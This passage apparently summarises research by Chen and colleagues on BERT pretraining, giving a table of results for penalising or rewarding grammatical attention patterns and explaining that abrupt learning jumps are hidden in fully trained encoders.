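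| Training | Pretraining loss | GLUE after fine-tuning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74 | 74 |
| Attention penalised throughout | 2.02 | 69 | 67 |
| Attention penalised for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74 | 75 |
| Attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 59 | 74 |

When grammatical attention patterns were penalized throughout training, the models never showed a clear jump in grammar, so the patterns do seem to contribute to it. But rewarding them throughout lowered the GLUE score by 15 points, and penalizing them briefly at the start did no harm. Grammatical attention is evidently only one of several things a model needs to learn, and too much emphasis on it can interfere with the others. Chen and colleagues caution that better training settings might eliminate the abrupt changes.

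The GLUE scores of fine-tuned models rose abruptly during the same part of pretraining, so fine-tuning doesn't always turn sudden learning into gradual improvement. The jump isn't visible in a finished BERT model because pretraining normally runs for a million steps, continuing long after these attention patterns have formed. Comparisons between finished encoders of different sizes can therefore look smooth even if each encoder learned some of its abilities suddenly.
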